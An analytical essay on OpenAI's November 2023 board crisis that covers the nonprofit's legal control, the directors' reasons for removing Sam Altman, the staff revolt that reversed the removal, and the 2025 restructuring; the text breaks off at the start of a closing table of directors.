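# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis as a test of nonprofit control over commercial AI

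## What the nonprofit board controlled on paper

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence developer, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which in 2019 set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board kept legal control of everything beneath it. Its directors served a mission: to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), in OpenAI's usage AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In November 2023 the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days he was back. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, give the sequence:

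- **17 November 2023:** the board removes Altman.
- **19 November:** Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming service Twitch, becomes interim chief executive.
- **20 November:** most of the staff sign a letter threatening to resign.
- **Night of 21 to 22 November:** OpenAI announces Altman's return.

Few similar cases exist. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) say they know of only three firms that took money from profit-seeking investors and let self-appointed directors override those investors for a mission sharply at odds with their interests.

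A hybrid organization pursues a social mission and commercial income together. It is always at risk of mission drift, in which the commercial aims gradually displace the social purpose. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, because income pays the wages and attracts the next investor, and each small concession to income looks reasonable at the time. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, has accused it of something close to mission drift. In *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, Jones quotes Musk's comparison of OpenAI to a group that set out to save the Amazon rainforest and became a lumber company.

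OpenAI's leaders foresaw that commercial interests could conflict with the nonprofit's mission. When OpenAI (2019) announced the commercial company, it called the new structure a "hybrid" of a for-profit and a nonprofit, and presented the nonprofit board's legal control as the main safeguard.

### The chain of companies

Jones reproduces OpenAI's chart of its structure. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains how the links within that structure worked.

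| Entity | Who owned it | Who controlled it | Who worked there |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit | Nobody: a charity without shares | Its board of directors | Two employees in 2023 |
| OpenAI GP LLC | The nonprofit, outright | The nonprofit | No reported staff; it existed to manage the companies below |
| Holding company | The nonprofit, employees and investors | OpenAI GP LLC | In 2019, as OpenAI LP, about 100 people |
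| OpenAI Global, LLC, the commercial subsidiary | The holding company, with a minority economic interest for Microsoft | OpenAI GP LLC | By 2023 about 700 people, here or in companies beneath it |

The nonprofit could control the companies below it without needing a majority of the shares. It shared ownership of the holding company with staff and investors, and the holding company shared the subsidiary's profits with Microsoft. But in a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business, while the limited partners put in money and have little say. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner of the holding company and the manager of the subsidiary. A structure map from late 2022 that Fortune (2023) reviewed also shows full governance rights for the nonprofit and ownership for employees and minority investors.

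Tax law also gave the nonprofit a reason to keep control. Jones explains that since 1998, American rules have let a charity share profits with private investors in a joint venture if the partnership's terms keep the charity working for public benefit. Giving the investors control would have put the nonprofit's tax exemption at risk. Ebrahim (2026) notes that investors in a business owned by a nonprofit typically get neither a board seat nor a vote for directors, because either would look like a conflict of interest.

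OpenAI capped the first round of investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Someone who put in $10 million in the first round could receive at most $1 billion, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high matters only if the company becomes one of the most valuable in history, which is the case OpenAI said it was planning for.

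Microsoft was by far the largest backer, with $1 billion in 2019 and about $13 billion by 2023. According to Fan and Nguyen, it could receive up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered a set part of its investment. It had no seat on the board. Its licences to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The board could therefore also cut off Microsoft's rights to future technology, but only once AGI existed.

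### The rules that bound the directors

Company directors normally owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, to the company and its shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe the duty to its purpose. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1991 that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by legal scholars, former OpenAI staff and others, cites that ruling in an open letter on OpenAI's duties. According to the letter, the 2015 founding certificate committed the nonprofit to funding AI research for the public benefit, and an April 2020 amendment replaced this with the present mission about AGI and humanity. That mission is very broad and left the directors wide discretion over what counted as serving it.

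The subsidiary's operating agreement bound it to the same priority. Under the agreement, which Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes in a second letter, the subsidiary's duties to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Investors and employees agreed to these terms. The agreement also advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI.

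Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms that invest in ordinary start-ups take board seats along with their shares, and can hire and fire senior management through the board. OpenAI's investors had given up that power before they invested.

Very few people could hold the directors to their duty. In general, only a charity's own directors and state attorneys general can sue to enforce its purpose, so the public had no standing even though OpenAI's purpose was to benefit humanity. The relevant attorneys general were those of Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, and California, where it held its assets. The California attorney general can ask a court to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes, as the consumer group Public Citizen pointed out to that office. Dissolution is a drastic remedy, and Aprill and her co-authors doubt that regulators with depleted budgets could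 intervene effectively at all.

Day to day, the directors answered to one another. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes the nonprofit's bylaws of January 2016. Under those bylaws, the sitting directors were the corporation's only members, and only members could elect or remove directors or amend the bylaws, so the board chose its own successors. A majority of the members could remove a director at any time, with or without cause, by signing a written consent. They did not have to hold a meeting or give notice.

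The board could dismiss an officer, such as the chief executive, but the procedure was slower than for removing a director. The directors could act at a meeting, with at least 48 hours' notice to every director, or in writing without one, if every director agreed, including a chief executive who sat on the board. Read together, the rules for removing directors and dismissing officers allowed a faster route. A majority could first sign a consent removing the directors who would object. The remaining directors would then be the whole board and could dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent within the hour.

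This text was not fully in force by 2023. It limits the board to seven directors, but OpenAI's March 2019 announcement lists eight, so the members had evidently changed at least that clause. The central power seems to have survived, since *Non-profit motives*, an article published as the crisis ended, describes bylaws that let a majority of directors add or remove board members. The article calls the board "answerable only to itself". The detailed powers of OpenAI GP LLC over the subsidiary are harder to check because OpenAI has not published the full operating agreement, but OpenAI's website said that this company had the power "to control and govern the for-profit subsidiary".

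### Six directors, four votes

Six people held these powers in November 2023. Three of them ran the company: president and board chair Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Altman. The three directors independent of management were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called six an unusually small number for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

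The board had been larger a year before. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2022, the annual tax return that American charities file, lists nine directors, six of them independent. Three of those six left during 2023, and their seats were still empty in November. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, left because his other investments created potential conflicts of interest. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who was running for president, followed.

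These departures lowered a majority of the board from five votes to four, which made removing a director easier. But they also ended the majority that the six outsiders had held over the three executives in 2022. The three remaining outsiders could remove an executive only if another executive sided with them, as Sutskever did.

The departures also undid one of Altman's public assurances. In *Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate*, from May 2023, he listed a majority-independent board among the provisions meant to keep OpenAI focused on its mission. After Hurd left, the board had three managers and three outsiders. OpenAI counted directors as independent if they held no equity, a looser test than having no job at the company. Its 2019 rules allowed a minority of directors to hold a financial stake, but barred those directors from voting where investors' interests and the mission might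 conflict. Fortune reported a stricter rule, under which no director could hold a stake.

Altman presented the board's power to fire him as part of OpenAI's design. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. Guest and Meaker (2023) recall in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* that he was then touring the world and describing OpenAI's structure as a barrier against the irresponsible development of powerful AI. He was right that the board could legally fire him, which required only four directors' signatures.

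### What the documents leave out

The charts and bylaws put the nonprofit at the top. Almost everything that made OpenAI worth controlling sat further down.

OpenAI reported two employees in the nonprofit's tax return for 2023, compared with about 700 in the business. The nonprofit's return for 2022 shows revenue of $44,485, expenses of about $1.3 million and year-end net assets of $18.6 million. By late 2023 investors valued the company at more than $80 billion. The nonprofit's revenue had been much higher in 2017, at $33.2 million, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Arm Showed Revenue of $45,000 Last Year*, which relays a CNBC report.

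The nonprofit had shrunk so much that in 2022 it did not have to submit audited accounts, which California requires only from charities with revenue of $2 million or more. The 2016 bylaws used the same threshold for requiring an audit committee, which had to exclude staff. If that clause still applied, the nonprofit no longer needed an audit committee either.

Many holding companies have hardly any staff beyond a board, and they govern large businesses without trouble. But such a parent usually owns most of the shares, so the people below it gain when it gains. At OpenAI, the employees held stakes that rose with the value of the business, whatever happened to the mission. The purple warning box on their paperwork said that the mission came first, but they still had just as much to lose if the business collapsed.

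The nonprofit did not control OpenAI's computing power either. Training large AI models takes enormous amounts of it, and a significant part of Microsoft's investment came as purchases of cloud computing rather than cash. Microsoft therefore supplied both the capital and the machines, though it had no vote on the board. Another Fortune article (2023) quotes an observer who said that OpenAI's investors formally had little say in its governance, "but they have a lot to say because they provide the capital".

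The documents gave the board authority to issue lawful orders to the subsidiary and replace the people who ran it, but no means of making an engineer stay or an investor put in the next billion. Aprill and her co-authors warn that even the most careful structure fails if directors neglect their duties. OpenAI's structure also carried the risk that the directors would act on their duties and nobody would follow their decisions.

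Whether the structure worked as a restraint therefore depends on three questions:

1. Could the board remove the chief executive against his will?
2. Could it make the removal last?
3. Did acting leave the mission better protected than before?

Whether the removal lasted is a separate question from whether it helped the mission. A removal that was reversed within days might still have helped if it led to stricter rules or more watchful directors, and one that lasted might have harmed the mission if the staff had then taken their work to a company whose directors had no duty to humanity.

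## Why the board removed Altman: statements and sworn testimony

OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in carrying out their responsibilities. The board gave no other reason at the time, and the announcement contained no example. The announcement also stated that a majority of the board was independent. This had just become true again because, with Altman and Brockman gone, the independent directors D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner outnumbered Sutskever three to one.

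Over the next three days, two executives who were not on the board rejected some explanations for Altman's removal. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told staff in a memo obtained by Axios that the board had not acted over "malfeasance" or over the company's financial, safety or security practices. He attributed the decision to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Shear, the new interim chief executive, wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Both men could only relay what the directors had told them, and Lightcap soon pressed for a new board.

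The directors knew far more than they disclosed, including the contents of a long memo from Sutskever, full of screenshots, which they showed to neither staff nor investors. Sutskever later said they kept their discussions secret before the removal because, if Altman had learned of them, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner has given much the same reason. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that the directors stayed silent afterwards because they felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They had just made Murati interim chief executive and were relying on her to calm the staff.

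### Toner's account of May 2024

Toner first gave details in a podcast interview six months after the removal. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not judge how well those processes worked. According to Toner, two executives had also described "psychological abuse" by Altman to the board and had supplied screenshots.

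These complaints are not equally serious. ChatGPT ran on a model that was already available, and OpenAI released it as a research preview, so an executive might honestly have thought it too minor to mention to the board. Altman's ownership of the fund is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's safeguards depended on knowing which directors had money at stake, although OpenAI has described the ownership as a temporary arrangement that brought him no financial gain. The third complaint, about false reports on safety reviews, matters most for the mission because a board cannot oversee safety without accurate reports.

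### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever described his 52-page memo under oath on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which a user posted on the forum LessWrong, contains part of his testimony. The independent directors had asked for the memo, most likely through D'Angelo, and Sutskever sent it only to them, as a disappearing email. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman.

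In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages, including internal messages, documents and photographs. Sutskever had also sent the board a separate memo criticizing Brockman, which may account for the difference in length. The magazine also drew on notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead who now runs its rival Anthropic. Tech Brew puts the notes at more than 200 pages. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the whole collection as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei left OpenAI almost three years before the removal, so his notes bear on whether the alleged pattern was old but cannot establish what happened in 2023.

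Sutskever's memo looked weaker once OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned him about how he had assembled it. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had also repeated her account of why Altman left Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran. She had heard it from Lightcap, but Sutskever had not spoken to Lightcap or to the other people he named as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had suggested that the directors interview several colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had.

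Sutskever had also not verified the memo's most serious safety allegation. He wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought of the need for the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that reviewed models before release, to review GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. He had not asked Kwon. When Eddy asked in 2025 whether the model had gone through the panel, Sutskever said he did not know. He said he had learned nothing since that changed his view of the episode, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

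Sutskever also testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Bloomberg reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, and some scholars believe that personal grievance drove the board. A demotion that autumn may have hardened Sutskever's distrust, but it came too late to have caused it.

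### The witnesses in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching the nonprofit's charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning it into a commercial business. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury in Oakland unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals (The Decoder, 2026).

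The jury therefore did not rule on the removal. Before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers had said that the case depended partly on "whether a jury believes the people who will testify", according to the newsletter Sources. The jurors settled the question of timing in less than two hours and did not have to decide whom they believed about November 2023.

The trial produced testimony from four people close to the decision. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour by Altman "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). In a recorded deposition played for the jury, McCauley spoke of resistance to oversight, lies, and repeated crises that stemmed from Altman's conduct. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had joined the board in 2018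 believing that its structure could resist investors' pressure, but the structure needed executives who kept the board informed. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports a former director's testimony that Altman's deceptions had fostered a culture of lying across the company.

Two of McCauley's concerns were more specific. One was that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in a test in India before the Deployment Safety Board approved it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists this among the red flags that led to the removal. The other was that Altman had misled a fellow director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley could speak directly to whether that claim was true, since the alleged lie was about her own intentions.

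In recorded testimony about the executives, Murati said she was worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also said he was deceptive at times. Sutskever confirmed the memo and said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". He told the court that behaviour like Altman's was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely, according to 97.9 WEVE. He had nonetheless changed sides during the crisis to keep the company from being destroyed.

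The jury also heard from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Answering a hypothetical question from Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, he said no board could accept a chief executive who released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. His opinion helps show what a board should do in such a case, but it is not evidence that Altman did these things.

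### The case for Altman

Altman's best support comes from a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board as part of the deal for his return, commissioned and oversaw it through a special committee. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the board's decision to a loss of trust between him and the directors rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also faulted the board for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

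In his deposition, Sutskever supported the criticism of the process, calling it "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced". Directors can lawfully dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust, even if nothing compels them to, so the finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal leaves open whether he misled them. OpenAI never released a written report that might settle this. Altman has said that directors who joined later received oral briefings, but another person involved disputed this to The New Yorker. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, though he said he could not assess the investigation itself.

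Taylor and Summers answered Toner and McCauley in May 2024 in The Economist, where the two former directors had just made a case for regulating AI companies. They rejected their predecessors' account, cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not prompted the removal, and pointed out that the model behind ChatGPT had been available for more than eight months before the chatbot's launch. They also wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. This first-hand evidence counts in his favour, but it covers the months after his return, when he had good reason to be careful with his board, while the complaints were about the years before.

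In March 2024, Altman apologized for how he had dealt with a director he believed was harming OpenAI, but he did not concede that he had deceived anyone. In court, Molo pressed him on whether he had a history of deception in business. Altman attributed Musk's attacks on OpenAI to jealousy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That may well be true of Musk, but it does not address the concerns of the directors, who removed Altman before Musk sued.

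### The explanations in the press

Journalists proposed several more dramatic causes in November 2023. The later evidence supports only one of them, and only in part.

| Explanation | Evidence from those involved | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Altman was commercializing too fast | Shear said the board supported commercialization; WilmerHale found that the pace of development was not the reason | Contradicted as the direct cause |
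| Q*, a research project on mathematical reasoning, had alarmed the board | Toner denied any single cause; Sutskever had wanted Altman out for at least a year | Unsupported, and unlikely as the trigger |
| Altman was raising money abroad for chip ventures | Bloomberg reported that Sutskever objected; Toner and McCauley did not list it among their main concerns in court | Left open |
| Altman wanted Toner out over a paper that praised Anthropic | McCauley testified that he misled a director in the dispute; Sutskever confirmed that he discussed removing Toner with Altman | Supported as one cause of distrust |

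The paper came out in October 2023. Toner and two co-authors at her Georgetown research centre compared how AI companies signal caution. They credited Anthropic with holding back a chatbot, whereas the release of ChatGPT had set off a rush among competitors. Altman objected that criticism from a director was damaging while federal regulators were investigating OpenAI. His objection was reasonable, and Sutskever agreed with it. Sutskever called the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing Toner. The quarrel became a reason to dismiss Altman because of the claim that he had then lied to one director about another's views.

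OpenAI's lawyer suggested a different motive when she asked Sutskever about Toner's connection with Open Philanthropy, a funder whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Sutskever also recalled that, on the weekend after the removal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had proposed it. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while Toner seemed to him to be the most supportive director. The talks ended almost immediately.

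Sutskever disliked the paper and opposed the merger, so loyalty to Anthropic cannot explain his vote. He recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought she was wrong. He and Toner both distrusted Altman, but they disagreed so much about what the mission required that they are unlikely to have removed him to carry out a common plan for the company.

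### Information and safety

Sutskever's memo and the announcement of 17 November are especially valuable evidence because they predate both the backlash and the lawsuit. Honesty is the central complaint in both. Toner and McCauley's testimony about candour, two and a half years later, repeated in more detail a reason the board had already given. Being under oath adds some weight, though all four witnesses had their own interests. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had cost them their seats, and Murati and Sutskever have since founded AI companies. Sutskever also had financial reasons to favour OpenAI, because he still held a stake that had grown in value since he left and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reports that a judge ordered a second deposition about that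 stake.

The accounts are less independent of one another than they appear, because much of the evidence about quarrels among executives comes from Murati. She gave the screenshots to Sutskever, who passed them to the directors. The directors' evidence about their own dealings with Altman is stronger, since they knew first-hand what he had told them and what he had left out. OpenAI's replies about ChatGPT and the startup fund mostly concern how much those omissions mattered.

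Safety entered the dispute mainly through such reports. The complaints about GPT-4 Turbo and India were about whether someone had skipped a review and whether Altman had been honest about it. WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not motivate the board is compatible with this. Directors who cannot rely on what they hear about safety reviews have an oversight problem, even if every model so far has been harmless. But there is no known case of Altman refusing a board order to hold back a model, so the removal is weak evidence on whether a nonprofit board can stop a product launch. It is much better evidence on whether such a board can find out what its commercial subsidiary is doing.

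The nonprofit had almost no staff of its own to check what executives reported. The board got most of its information about Altman's management from colleagues who had turned against him, and it acted without interviewing the people those colleagues named. It then had to justify removing him to the company's staff, using evidence it had not verified and could not publish without exposing Murati.

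## How the removal was reversed and what the new board did

Only the board had the legal power to bring Altman back. Anyone else who wanted him back had to either persuade the three independent directors, who could outvote Sutskever, or make OpenAI unworkable without him.

### From removal to revolt

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision to remove Sam Altman minutes before the public did on Friday, 17 November. The board was not required to warn Microsoft, but OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computing power. Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment.

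OpenAI's staff could withhold their work. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chair, resigned within hours, as did the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, and two other senior researchers. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told the directors on a video call that they were endangering the company and so violating their responsibilities. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

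Toner had the better legal argument, since a duty to benefit humanity does not require any particular company to survive. But Kwon had a practical point, because researchers who left would have kept building AI elsewhere. OpenAI's collapse would have served the mission only if their work had stopped or moved somewhere safer.

Over the weekend, Microsoft and the venture firms Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia sought Altman's return, and investors drew up a list of replacement directors that reportedly included Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive. On Saturday the directors agreed in principle to resign, but they let a deadline pass without doing so. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati, the interim chief executive, wanted to rehire them both.

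The directors tried to keep OpenAI going without Altman, but that also required other people's consent. Amodei declined to merge Anthropic with OpenAI. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly declined offers to lead the company. Shear accepted, but he promised to investigate the removal process, which he said had "seriously damaged our trust", PYMNTS reported. According to Bloomberg, he was prepared to leave if the board could not explain to him why it had removed Altman.

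Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Microsoft then assured OpenAI's employees that it would have jobs for all of them. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their pay.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made a mass resignation credible, because they could leave without losing their salaries or colleagues. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the directors could not hold anyone back. Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's existing technology. "We are below them, above them, around them," Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher. By hiring the staff, Microsoft could acquire most of what the nonprofit controlled without buying any voting rights.

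### The staff letter

On Monday, 20 November, employees wrote in an open letter to the board that the way it had removed Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and company", and that the directors had shown themselves "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They complained that the board had never supplied evidence for its allegations. They also objected, in a passage quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, that the board had replaced Murati within two days, after managers had worked "around the clock" towards an agreement.

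The signatories accused the directors of saying that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". People on the call with Kwon told The New York Times that Toner had said it *could* be. The letter's wording made her sound indifferent to OpenAI's survival, whereas her version left open whether the mission required it.

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the staff's two demands. They wanted every current director to resign after appointing two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and they wanted the board to reinstate Altman and Brockman. The signatories first wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, but then, more firmly, that they would "take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands.

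The number of names grew through the day:

- **Early reports on 20 November:** more than 500 of about 700 employees, according to Fortune (2023).
- **A published copy of the letter:** 599 signatures, by Silicon Republic's count.
- **End of 20 November:** 747 of 770, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Axios gave the total as 745.

Sutskever was among the first signatories. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote that day. The three outsiders still had a majority without him, but they had lost the only director who worked at OpenAI and could defend the decision to its staff. Murati also signed, although most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo had come from her. The group complaining to the board about missing evidence therefore included the board's main source.

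### What the signatures can and cannot reveal

The employees also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a tender offer, in which an investor buys shares from employees who could not otherwise easily sell them. The offer valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, up from $29 billion at the previous sale.

Take an employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the earlier price. As an illustration that ignores dilution, tax and any limit on how much each person could sell:

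$$\$1\text{ million} \times \frac{86}{29} \approx \$2.97\text{ million}$$

If the staff left and the sale collapsed, the same shares might be worth nothing, so each percentage point added to the chance of a rescue was worth about $30,000 to this employee. But one more signature among 700 would barely have changed that chance. Money is therefore a better explanation for why the staff as a group wanted Altman back than for why any one person signed.

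An employee could have signed the letter out of belief in the mission, personal loyalty to Altman, peer pressure or fear. Toner later said that many employees were afraid of retaliation if they did not support Altman. The motives of later signers are especially hard to judge, because once most colleagues had signed, a missing name would have stood out.

Few signatories have explained themselves since. Sutskever said he wanted to save the company, which is compatible with concern for both the mission and his stake. In December 2023 Business Insider reported pressure to sign, and an employee told the outlet anonymously that nobody had wanted to go to Microsoft. If that was true, part of the threat was a bluff, but the directors could not safely assume so. Even if only a third of the staff had left, OpenAI might have lost the people it most needed.

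### The settlement

The two sides reached a deal on the night of 21 November. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Taylor became chair of an interim board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the one director who stayed. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct, which became the WilmerHale review.

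The staff did not get everything they had asked for, since D'Angelo kept his seat and Hurd did not return. The departing directors lost on the main question of who ran the company, but they kept Altman off the board for the time being and secured an inquiry they would not control. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Thrive's tender offer went ahead.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the review, along with three new independent directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. On paper, this board could remove him more easily than its predecessor could. If the old rule still applied, removing a director took four of seven votes, and the independent directors now held six, so they no longer needed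 an executive's vote.

### The plan to give up control

The new board's most consequential decision about the nonprofit was a plan to end its control of the business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the commercial subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public benefit. The PBC would run the business without the nonprofit's oversight. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and spend the proceeds on charitable work in areas such as health and education.

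OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. Its need for their money again gave investors leverage. When the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed in spring 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, it disclosed that the sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

This time two public officials could push back: the attorneys general of Delaware, Kathy Jennings, and California, Rob Bonta. Jennings, who represented the charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the planned conversion first emerged. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes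 review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI also cited its discussions with the two offices when it changed course, so the evidence for their influence doesn't come only from the department, which has reason to advertise it.

Ten days after the retreat, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable purpose.

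### The structure of October 2025

The restructuring went through in October 2025 on conditions set by both attorneys general. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) values that stake at $130 billion, which implies that the company was worth $500 billion. The restructuring also ended the caps on investors' profits. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above those caps, which might have been worth far more than its new stake or nothing, in exchange for ordinary equity it could start spending.

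The nonprofit's control no longer depends on the size of its stake. It holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it can also remove them, though the text does not describe that power as exclusive. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, merge, or create other shares that vote on directors. The nonprofit can still give up its Class N shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, which gives the attorney general time to act but not a veto.

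The nonprofit's right to appoint the company's directors matters less when its own directors fill those seats, and at first all but one of them also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The removal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is an obvious counterexample, but it also supports his case, since it was reversed and the directors behind it lost their seats.

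The conditions are strictest on safety. When the company's directors decide "safety and security issues", they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In other decisions they can weigh profit as usual. The effect of this rule therefore depends heavily on what counts as a safety issue. Shortening the tests before a product launch, for example, is both a safety decision and a commercial one. In a September review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security issues".

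The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require changes and halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend board meetings and must receive the same information as the directors, including any about safety. This access addresses a weakness of 2023, when the board relied on executives' private complaints to learn about safety reviews. Halting one release is also a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and gives staff less reason to revolt.

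The nonprofit's board lost its power to decide alone when OpenAI had achieved AGI, which had been its leverage over Microsoft. An independent panel must now verify any declaration of AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

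### The board and its powers in late 2026

| Date | Directors of the nonprofit |
|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
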